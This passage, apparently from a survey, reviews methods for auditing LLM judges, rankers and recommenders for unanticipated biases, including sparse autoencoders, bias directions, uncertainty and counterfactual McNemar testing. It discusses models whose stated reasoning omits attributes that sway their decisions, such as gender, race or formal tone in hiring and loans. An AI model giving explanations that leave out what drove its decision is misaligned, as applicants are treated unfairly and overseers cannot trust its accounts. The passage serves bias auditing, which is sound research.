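A judge choosing between two answers works much like a ranker that compares documents in pairs, and length, formality or a confident tone can influence both more than it should. A bias found in a judge is therefore worth testing for in a ranker. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) applies a similar injection step to recommendation, adding biased text to the material that models see when they review papers, shop or recruit. But its bias terms come from a fixed list, so it can only confirm biases that someone already suspected.

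JudgeBench questions have correct answers, so an auditor can collect the mistakes a model makes on them. This doesn't work for recommending hiking jackets, because there is no correct jacket. Auditors could use purchases or hiring outcomes as an imperfect substitute for correct answers. They could also try to explain the model's preferences without first sorting them into right and wrong. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It used 50 pairs of scored answers to propose six candidate biases, including a preference for polished or prestigious language.

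A judge also evaluates the text itself, whereas a ranker often evaluates something the text describes. Extra detail can improve an answer, but a more detailed description doesn't make a jacket more waterproof, so a preference for detail may be partly justified in a judge and much less so in a shopping assistant.

### Candidates from free text

Kruspe looked for bias in a single story about two friends. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, applied a similar idea to thousands of stories and compared the results between groups. They asked models for stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in one of 87 real-world settings, from a dental office to a stock exchange. They indicated gender through first names and stated race and religion outright, as in "Henry, a Muslim". The two-character version alone produced more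 than 29,000 stories per model.

Another model, Qwen3 32B, then listed the main characteristics of each character and checked the list against the story. It split compound descriptions, so "confident public speaker" became "confident" and "public speaker". A program merged phrases with similar embeddings, such as "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter". In a manual check of 50 stories, the lists captured about 98% of the relevant characteristics, and 93% of the entries were correct.

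The next step looks for characteristics that are more common in one group than in another. For a characteristic Y and a group A, the distinctiveness score is:

S(Y, A) = (n_A − n_min) ÷ N_A

Here n_A is the number of lists for group A that contain Y, n_min is the lowest such number among the other groups, and N_A is the total number of lists for group A. The researchers kept an association if its score was above zero and its p-value was below 0.05 in a chi-squared test of whether Y is spread unevenly across the groups. They then used Qwen3 32B to remove characteristics that by definition could apply to only one group, such as "female" for women.

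The method produced hundreds of associations for most groups. Pan and colleagues highlight several that go beyond the usual stereotypes, including Black characters as successful entrepreneurs and Asian characters as medical professionals. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes longer lists of associations. In the two-character stories by Llama 3.2 3B, for example, women were often nervous or anxious, and men were supportive. Qwen3 8B tended to describe Asian characters as quiet.

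A group can score high on a characteristic that is more common in other groups, because the formula compares the group only with the lowest of the others. Suppose "nervous" appears in 100 of 1,000 lists for group A, and in 120, 110 and 60 of 1,000 lists for the other three. Group A scores (100 − 60)/1,000, or 0.04, even though "nervous" appears more often for two other groups. This helps explain why "medical professional" is among the top associations for both Asian and Middle Eastern characters.

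Many of the associations are also weak. The average score was below 0.01 for every group, so a typical characteristic appeared in less than one extra list per hundred. Some associations may be due to chance, because the researchers used the same p-value threshold of 0.05 however many characteristics they tested. If the groups did not differ, the p-values that passed would average about 0.025. In the one-character stories by Llama 3.2 3B, they averaged 0.020 for women and 0.024 for men, so chance could account for many of the 282 gender associations. The averages for religion were around 0.01, which is stronger evidence of real differences, but many of those associations are unsurprising, such as Buddhists who meditate.

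The wording of the prompt also affects which associations appear. When the researchers asked for stories about negative experiences, the number of associations for women rose from 277 to 524. The link between Asian characters and struggling to communicate, which Pan and colleagues present as a discovery, was among the top associations only in those stories.

Associations like these are only a starting point for an audit of recommendations. A model that writes Asian characters as quiet might also undervalue Asian applicants for management jobs, but auditors would have to test it on job applications to find out. They could also run the same analysis on the reasons a recommender gives to different users, which would be closer to the task being audited. They would still have to choose the groups in advance, because the method discovers only the characteristics associated with each group.

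### What each approach needs and misses

| Source of candidates | What it needs | Main work | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A sample of the task's inputs | 90 requests to o3 for three tasks, costing $1.19 | Attributes that seem irrelevant to the proposing model |
| Errors | Right answers, a starting list and the judge's explanations | Nearly 3,000 rewritten answers per round, plus 620 for each candidate tested | Preferences that don't lead to errors |
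| Free text | A list of groups and thousands of outputs | About 20 hours to generate two-character stories and 18 for each major stage of extraction | Groups not on the list, and preferences that affect choices but not descriptions |

These costs are not directly comparable, because the $1.19 covers only o3's suggestions, while the figures for errors include testing. Arcuschin and colleagues' whole study cost $5,043, almost all of it for creating and testing the edited inputs. Suggestions from inputs are still so cheap that an auditor has little reason to stop at 30 examples or one proposing model, though each extra candidate adds the expense of its own test.

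An auditor of a ranker would probably begin with the inputs, because analyzing them requires neither correct answers nor a list of groups. Errors are worth studying where trusted relevance labels exist, as they do for some document searches. Free text is most useful when the product writes descriptions of people or items.

### Attributes that nobody proposes

An attribute that no person or model proposes will never be tested. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own pipeline and consider it unavoidable in any automated search of this kind. When an audit finds no further bias, that result therefore applies only to the candidates on its list. Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in a model to check whether their pipeline would find them, but they used 20 concepts that the pipeline had already proposed. The test measured how well the later stages work, but it couldn't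 show how many biases o3 had failed to propose. To measure that, someone who hadn't seen o3's suggestions would have to choose which biases to plant.

One remedy is to add proposals from people. The pipeline accepts them alongside or in place of o3's, and Arcuschin and colleagues used this option to test concepts from one task in another. English proficiency had been an unverbalised bias in loan decisions. In hiring, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, but the model usually cited it openly. Job applicants, sellers and others who depend on the rankings may suggest biases that neither researchers nor models would think of, like the carer in the résumé example.

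Auditors can also use several proposing models. When Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, BiasScope validated 29 biases with Qwen2.5 72B as the teacher, 19 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and nine with gpt-oss-20B. The list depends on the teacher, but the counts don't show how much the three lists overlap. Models trained on similar text may miss the same biases, so three models are unlikely to be as good as three independent sources.

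Repeating the search also helps, because a single run can miss a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their loan audit of Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. Gender bias appeared in all five runs, English proficiency bias in four, and minority ethnicity bias in two. They also suggest using an evolutionary algorithm to discard weak candidates and refine promising ones over many rounds.

BiasScope works in rounds. For Qwen3 8B, successive rounds added nine biases, then four, then one, then none. Lai and colleagues describe this as the model gradually running out of discoverable biases, but it could equally mean that the teacher model could not generate new candidates from that set of questions. In a separate single-round experiment, they increased the data from a quarter of a 9,000-pair collection to all of it, and the number of biases found in Mistral 7B rose from 12 to 27.

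Another remedy is to look for candidates in numerical patterns, which doesn't depend on a model thinking of the right attribute. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, extracted features from the embeddings of more than 27,000 pairs of answers and used them to predict which answer a judge would choose. Sparse autoencoders produced the features that were easiest to interpret. These networks break an embedding down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one text.

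## Proposing candidate biases from model internals and uncertainty

Wedgwood and colleagues looked for patterns in the text that a judge had read. An auditor who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also record its internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading). This activity may show that the model represents an attribute, such as an applicant's age, even if its written reasoning never mentions age. An auditor without the weights can still estimate how certain the model is about its choices. Both approaches can suggest candidate biases, but confirming them takes an experiment.

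### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each stage of processing, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into features that are easier to interpret. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common version:

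z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the original list and z holds the features. TopK keeps the K largest features and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The second line uses the few active features to build x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. Because only a few features can be active for any one text, each tends to respond to a single concept. In a network trained on news headlines, for instance, one feature responded to protests and another to cats.

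The auditor then looks for features that predict which items the model prefers. To describe such a feature in words, the auditor shows another language model some texts that strongly activate the feature and some that don't, and asks what sets the first group apart. To test the description, the auditor can have a language model use it to label new texts, then check whether the labels match the feature's activity.

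*SparseRM* (2025) applies this approach to the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B. Of the ten features most relevant to a test of truthfulness, it links four to judging whether a statement is correct. One is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", but another concerns jokes and pranks. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a reward model and sorts its features by whether their activity rises or falls with human preference. Those that rise with preference include ethical considerations and structured, analytical writing. An auditor would be more interested in features that predict a preference but have no obvious connection to quality.

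The descriptions can be misleading. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, discuss a feature in a Gemma 2 model that was automatically described as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. Their system tested alternative descriptions on new prompts, and the results showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French. An auditor who trusted the original description would have tested the wrong attribute.

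Their system ran up to four rounds of revision, and a revised description beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which model wrote the descriptions. These rates are weak evidence that revision helps, because if four revised descriptions compete with one original and all five are equally good, a revised one will come first 80% of the time.

### What the features reveal about preferences

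The network can also work on embeddings, which don't require access to the model under audit. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven collections of paired answers in which people had chosen the better one. They subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained a separate autoencoder on the differences in each collection. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair.

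GPT-5 described each feature after seeing five pairs in which it was highly active. A smaller version of the model then marked which answer in each of 300 other pairs fitted the description better. The researchers kept a feature only if these marks correlated significantly with its activity, after correcting for the number of features tested. They then estimated its link with people's choices:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

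In this formula, z is the feature's activity, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Including ℓ prevents a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for something that long answers tend to contain. The last column below shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes by when it has the feature.

| Collection | Feature | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
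|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | 13% | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Recommends places off the beaten path | 13% | −7 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |

Few auditors would have listed a preference against sustainable options as a candidate bias, and this example also shows why a feature needs interpretation. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the people who rated answers for Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to many of the questions. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid the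 subject when it is relevant.

The researchers measured how well the features captured people's preferences using AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and retained 84% of the improvement available from the full embeddings. A reward model trained directly on the choices reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. The remaining third may include preferences that an auditor would want to know about.

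Three outside researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. In another check, at least one active feature matched people's own explanations of their choices 60% of the time. Random inactive features matched 33% of the time, so the language model that did the matching accepted matches fairly easily.

Movva and colleagues point out that their features may correlate with people's choices without causing them. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. To apply the method to a ranker, an auditor could pair each selected item with one the ranker passed over from the same pool. The auditor would have to separately add comparisons with the rest of the pool, such as whether a product was the cheapest.

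### The case against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have performed poorly in other uses. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations from 2025. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B. The other tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and further training were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

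Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept somebody has already named. A classifier trained on the original activity has an advantage on such tasks because the autoencoder's approximation of that activity loses some information. But the classifier can't list concepts that nobody has named. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher doesn't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Height, for example, is unknown in this sense if an auditor hasn't thought to check for it.

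They add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. A feature that misses half the texts about sustainability is a poor detector, but it can still suggest sustainability to an auditor, who can then label the texts directly.

This is a good argument for using autoencoders at the proposal stage, but the distinction was drawn after the results were in, and it rests on a few successes. Movva and Emma Pierson co-wrote both the position paper and the preference study. The most useful evidence is a direct comparison in the preference study, where the autoencoder produced more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as prompting a language model to suggest them. It also found the preference against refusals in LMArena, which the prompting method missed.

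### Directions of bias inside a judge

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, started with known biases and looked for them in the internal activity of judge models. They had the models score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10. They then added cues that left the factual content unchanged, such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" at the start, or a note on what share of reviewers had found the answer helpful. The cues covered seven types of bias, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version.

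Unfavourable cues lowered the average score of all seven judges, from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues had much less effect overall, and some backfired. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that most reviewers liked an answer lowered its score on all nine sets of questions, by about half a point on average. An auditor who tested only whether praise from reviewers inflated scores would have missed this. Some of these effects may not be biases, because a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful could be evidence about its quality.

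To find the directions, the researchers ran three open models on each answer with and without a cue and recorded the internal activity at the last token, or piece of text, before the score. They subtracted one recording from the other to get the change associated with the cue. They kept the cases where the score shifted substantially and summarised the changes as a single direction, for example with a kind of median. They also trained classifiers to distinguish biased from ordinary activity and used the direction that best separated the two. The directions from the two approaches had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

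They then altered the activity h at one layer while the judge was working:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction of the bias and α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding an unfavourable direction lowered the scores of answers without the cue. Subtracting it from the activity for answers with the cue brought their scores back close to the original. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect, so the result was not due to general disruption. Directions taken from a different type of bias had 40–50% of the correct direction's effect, still more than random directions, which suggests that the biases partly overlap inside the model.

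The directions also helped predict which answers would lose at least one point because of a cue. A simple predictor based on them had an AUC of 0.82 on three sets of questions kept out of training, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. A more complex predictor did better on familiar questions but fell to 0.75 on the new ones. The new questions used cues that had already appeared in training, so these results don't show that either predictor would detect a bias nobody had listed.

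This method best fits a ranker that scores one item at a time. An auditor could run a résumé with and without a given phrase, record the difference in the model's activity, and see whether the direction of that difference predicts lower scores elsewhere. When a model ranks a pool of 100 posts together, its final activity reflects all of them, and changing one post can affect the others' chances. Xu and colleagues did not test lists, so it is unclear whether a stable direction would emerge there.

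### Measuring associations between concepts

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, proposed measuring bias from how a model represents concepts, without collecting test questions. The auditor names a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female". The method, BiasLens, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes sentences about a concept, and a classifier learns to distinguish the model's activity on them from its activity on random text. This gives a direction for the concept.
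2. The method pushes the model's activity in that direction while it reads a neutral prompt. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity before and after into features, and the difference between them, after rescaling, represents the concept.
3. The bias score is the gap between the target's similarity to one reference and its similarity to the other:

Bias = |cos(target, reference 1) − cos(target, reference 2)|

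The researchers compared BiasLens with four older measures based on how well models classified reviews, using six concepts such as food and service. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, BiasLens had a rank correlation of 0.94 with one older measure, which means the two rankings of the six concepts differed only by a swap of two adjacent concepts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with another older measure was −0.94, almost a complete reversal. The older measures also gave conflicting rankings for this model, so it is hard to say which measure was wrong.

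Gao and colleagues then looked for less familiar biases in Gemma 2 2B. For surgery, the contrast between public and private insurance scored 0.113, higher than the contrasts between male and female (0.085) and rich and poor (0.047). They interpret this as a sign that insurance status could bias clinical judgements. But they measured associations between concepts, not medical decisions, and the score doesn't show which type of insurance the model associates more closely with surgery. Kruspe's tall firefighter example has the same limitation, because an association in a story need not affect a decision.

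The auditor still has to name all three concepts, so BiasLens can't find an attribute that nobody has proposed. But generating the sentences takes minutes, which makes it practical to check a long list of combinations and send the highest-scoring ones for proper testing.

### Kruspe's proposal: uncertainty and explanations

Kruspe wanted auditors to be able to use her method on any model, including commercial ones, so she avoided examining internal activity. She reasoned that a model learns about a subject from both biased text and text that contradicts it. This conflict should make the model less certain, so an auditor could look for biases where its answers vary.

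She suggested three ways to measure uncertainty. An auditor can paraphrase a request and see whether the answer changes, compare several models or repeated runs of one model, or ask the model how confident it is. One example is translating an English sentence about a doctor into German, which has different words for male and female doctors. If a tool shows several possible translations in which the doctor's gender differs, the user can see that the model had to guess.

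In this example, a stronger bias could go unnoticed, because a model that chose the male word every time would show no variation. Kruspe acknowledged that her methods might miss a bias that was heavily overrepresented in the training data. She also thought it unlikely that models with different data and designs would all share a bias. But in Xu and colleagues' study, unfavourable cues lowered the scores given by all seven judges, which came from five developers.

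Kruspe's explanation methods are meant to find the parts of an input that affect the output. An auditor can delete or replace words in a résumé, one phrase at a time, and check whether the decision changes. This could reveal an attribute that nobody had listed, because the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which phrases matter. Changing one phrase at a time can miss the effects of combinations, so Kruspe also suggested fitting a simpler model to the results of many changes. An auditor can also ask the model to explain its decision step by step, but she warned that such explanations can be unreliable. Arcuschin and colleagues later showed that these explanations can leave out attributes that affect the decision.

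### When a biased model is confident

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, provide a way to check Kruspe's premise. They gave ten open models sentences such as "The physician praised the nurse for her quick response during the emergency" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. They then swapped "her" for "his", which should not change the answer. For each version, they calculated a certainty c between 0 and 1 from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. They set D to c if the answer was right and −c if it was wrong, and scored the pair as:

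U = 1 − ½|D(her) − D(his)|

A score of 1 means the model treated both versions alike. Suppose a model is completely certain that "her" refers to the nurse and that "his" refers to the physician. D is 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one, so U is 0, the worst possible score. But a search for uncertain answers would miss both cases because the model is certain in each.

Mistral 7B came close to this pattern. On WinoBias, an older collection of such sentences, it was the second most confident of the ten models and the fourth most accurate, but it ranked ninth for fairness. On the researchers' own collection of 31,756 sentences, it came last for fairness, with an average U of 0.678. Pythia 1B had the best fairness score on that collection, 0.815, although it was the least accurate and most uncertain model. A highly uncertain model can therefore be less biased than a confident one.

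Uncertainty can still show a bias that doesn't appear in the answers. Falcon 40B correctly chose the nurse in both versions of another sentence, but it gave the nurse a probability of 83% when the pronoun was "her" and 39% when it was "his", barely ahead of the physician at 37%. The evidence of bias is the gap between the two versions, which an auditor can measure only after thinking of gender. Uncertainty is therefore better suited to testing a candidate bias than to proposing one, especially when the effect is too small to change the decision.

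### Uncertainty in recommendations

In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and colleagues studied uncertainty and fairness together in recommenders. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model from Google, to recommend 25 films or songs to fans of particular directors or artists. They compared the lists from neutral requests with the lists from requests that mentioned one of 30 values of eight demographic attributes. The table gives the unfairness score that Zhang and colleagues had used, which is the difference between the highest and lowest Jaccard similarity to the neutral list among the groups.

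| Attribute | Number of values | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4 | 0.260 | 0.348 |
| Continent | 3 | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| Occupation | 5 | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| Nationality | 7 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| Race | 4 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| Physique | 2 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Age | 3 | 0.033 | 0.054 |

Religion had the largest gap in both domains. An attribute with more values has more chances to produce an extreme one, which may help explain the low figures for gender and physique. But the number of values can't explain why religion, with four, scored so much higher than nationality, with seven. A religious user might welcome some of the changes.

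Sah and colleagues discuss uncertainty mostly by reviewing earlier work. One study they cite found that recommendations were less accurate when the model was more uncertain, but this finding concerns accuracy rather than bias. Their main results don't show whether Gemini was less certain about the attributes with the largest gaps, so they neither support nor refute Kruspe's premise. They also used settings that minimise random variation, which suits a comparison of groups but removes the variation between repeated runs that Kruspe wanted to measure.

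Even a link would be hard to interpret. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that stability depended heavily on the individual prompt, so recommendations may be unstable simply because a request was vague or many items suited it equally well.

### Which methods need the weights

| Method | Needs the model's weights? | Must the auditor name the attribute first? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the items | No | No |
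| Sparse autoencoder on internal activity | Yes | No |
| Directions of bias inside a judge | Yes | Yes |
| BiasLens | Yes | Yes |
| Certainty compared between paired inputs | No, if the service reports answer probabilities | Yes |
| Repeated runs, paraphrases or several models | No | No |
| Deleting or replacing parts of the input | No | No |

For a closed commercial ranker, the most practical ways to propose candidate biases are using embeddings and changing the input. An auditor could also look for candidates inside an open model and test them on the commercial one, much as Lai and colleagues used small judges to find biases that affected larger ones. However, Xu and colleagues found that the structure of the bias directions carried over only partly between their three open models. A bias found in an open model could therefore be absent from the commercial ranker, which may also have biases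 that the open model lacks.

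## Testing candidates by changing one attribute at a time

A candidate concept is only a guess until an experiment shows that changing the attribute changes the model's decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues presented a pipeline that automates this experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It generates two versions of many inputs, differing only in the attribute, and tests whether the target model's decisions favour one version. It also drops any attribute given as a reason in the model's output, because the researchers were looking for unverbalised biases.

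### Writing the two versions

For each concept and input, GPT-4.1 mini writes a positive version, in which the attribute is present or stronger, and a negative version, in which it is absent or weaker. It is instructed to keep everything else as similar as possible. It might vary gender by changing "Allen Kelly (He/him)" to "Allison Kelly (She/her)", but it has to rewrite whole sentences to vary tone.

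GPT-5.2 then rates up to 100 pairs for each concept on a scale from 1 (not a valid comparison) to 5 (only the target attribute changed). The filter keeps a concept if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. It removed 235 of 556 concepts, or 42%.

Many of these tests failed because some attributes are hard to change alone. To vary the prestige of an applicant's school, GPT-4.1 mini swapped Harvard for a community college, which also changed the bachelor's degree to a two-year associate degree. To make applicants look older, it gave them longer careers, and none of these pairs were acceptable. Shortened résumés were 35% shorter than the originals, but they had also lost achievements. The audit therefore does not establish whether age or résumé length affects hiring decisions, although both are plausible biases.

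One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand to check the filter. The researcher's scores were within one point of GPT-5.2's in 80% of cases. This is a loose standard, because one point can be the difference between an acceptable score (4) and an unacceptable one (3).

### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 loan applications, each written in a formal and a casual version. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 1,750 applications. In the other 250, called discordant pairs, it approves only the formal version 160 times and only the casual version 90 times. Formality raises the approval rate by (160 − 90)/2,000, or 3.5 percentage points.

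McNemar's test shows whether a gap like this could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 1,750 pairs with matching decisions, because they contain no evidence about which version the model prefers. If formality made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. In the example, χ² is 70²/250, or 19.6. If the attribute had no effect, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The p-value for 19.6 is about 0.00001, meaning that 250 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about once in 100,000 tries.

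The 90 flips towards the casual version show how noisy the decisions are. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response to each version, with settings that allow random variation, so some decisions would have flipped even if the two versions had been identical. An auditor who reported that tone changed 12.5% of decisions would count that noise as bias.

The p-value from this formula is approximate, and less accurate when there are few discordant pairs. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, works well for small samples. If 15 pairs flip, 12 one way and three the other, the formula above gives a p-value of 0.020 and the mid-p version gives 0.021. The traditional exact test gives 0.035, which is more cautious than necessary and makes real effects easier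 to miss.

### Testing many concepts

If an auditor tests 60 concepts that have no effect and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about three will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. With 60 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, and the formality result still passes easily.

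That guarantee applies to a single run. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline 21 times, once for each combination of three tasks and seven models, and reported 52 significant effects in total. At 5% per run, one false positive among the 52 would be unsurprising.

The correction also hides small effects when the list of concepts is long. In a separate test of 281 concepts, Gemma 2 9B approved loans 1.8 points more often for African-American applicants, with a p-value of 0.002. That would be fairly strong evidence if only one concept had been tested, but the threshold for 281 concepts is 0.0002. The researchers reported one effect from this test as significant, a preference for smaller loans relative to income, but its p-value of 0.001 is also above their stated threshold.

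The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/60, the second with 0.05 × 2/60, and so on. Every concept up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold passes. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported effects should be false, which is a sensible target for a search whose results will be tested further. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses the procedure to audit software that matches candidates to jobs.

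### Stopping early

Testing every concept on every input would waste money on concepts with huge effects and concepts with none. The pipeline starts with 20 inputs from each of ten clusters and doubles that number at each stage. But checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a low p-value. The O'Brien–Fleming rule compensates with very strict early thresholds:

threshold = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

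Here, t is the share of the inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that makes the formula equal the final threshold when t is 1. For 60 concepts, z is about 3.34. The last column below assumes that flips in the formality example occur at a steady rate.

| Share of inputs used | Threshold for stopping | p-value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00000000002 | 0.03 |
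| 50% | 0.000002 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |

After a quarter of the data, the threshold is about 2 in 100 billion, so only an overwhelming effect would stop the test then. The formality test would have to continue well past the halfway point.

The pipeline also stops testing concepts that are unlikely to reach significance. Once it has at least 25 discordant pairs for a concept, it simulates the remaining data, assuming the effect stays the same size, and drops the concept for futility if fewer than 1% of the simulations reach significance. For example, adding pronouns after a candidate's name lowered one model's acceptance rate from 29.1% to 27.5% (p = 0.059), but almost none of the simulations reached significance. That is a reason to stop spending money on the concept, but it doesn't show that pronouns have no effect. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the two stopping rules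 together saved about a third of the total cost.

### Checking the stated reasoning

The pipeline uses GPT-5 mini to read the model's reasoning and judge whether it cites an attribute to justify its decision. Just repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. Before any testing, the pipeline drops attributes that the model cites in more than 30% of its responses to the original inputs. Later it checks the discordant pairs and drops an attribute if more than 30% of those responses cite it. An attribute is an unverbalised bias if it passes both McNemar's test and these checks.

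The check removes most of the effects the pipeline finds. When QwQ-32B decided on loans, 99 concepts passed McNemar's test, and the check removed 96 of them. Some of the removed effects were much larger than those reported. In hiring, an address in the same city as the job raised one acceptance rate by 20 points, and a sentence about willingness to learn raised one by 18. An auditor looking for unanticipated biases should keep effects like these, because a model can openly cite a reason that nobody expected it to use.

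Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand to test how accurately GPT-5 mini identified citations. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5 mini matched their consensus 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. It was more likely to report a citation that wasn't there than to miss one. For instance, it tended to count any mention of a loan's purpose as a reason for the decision. The exact choice of a 30% threshold makes little difference, because only about 8% of the concepts checked in discordant pairs had citation rates between 20% and 40%.

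It is harder to classify cases where a model mentions an attribute only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. Under the paper's formal definition, such a dismissal counts as citing the attribute, but the paper's discussion of limitations treats it as a mistake by the checker. Whether some of Grok's effects count as unverbalised biases could therefore depend on which reading is used. The check is also weaker for newer models, which show less of their reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives outside users only summaries.

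### What the pipeline found

The hiring task used 1,336 résumés and a software engineering job at Meta. The loan task used 2,500 synthetic applications, and the university task used 1,500. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the unverbalised biases, with effects in percentage points.

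| Task | What the models favoured | Models affected | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish ability | 1 (QwQ-32B) | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Racial and ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
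| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial and ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Some of the 52 significant effects reflect the same bias. In hiring alone, six concepts were versions of gender, differing in whether the edit changed a pronoun, a first name or a label such as "male Director".

A model missing from a row may still have the bias. Grok has no entry for admissions, mainly because its responses so often mention applicants' backgrounds openly. For one concept about race, Grok cited the attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the check removed the concept for Grok but kept it for GPT-4.1.

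The less familiar preferences, for Spanish, good English and formal writing, seem specific to certain tasks and models. In hiring, for example, the effect of formality was −1.3 points and not significant.

Newer models may behave differently from older ones even on familiar attributes. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They planned 36 comparisons of racial and gender groups in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2). An effect of 3 to 5 points would have been easy to see.

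But the two studies differ in more than the age of the models. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each task and turned off the models' reasoning where they could. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tested three 32-billion-parameter models related to Qwen and found that reasoning removed some flips and created others, so an auditor should use the same reasoning setting as the product being audited.

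### Planted biases and repeated runs

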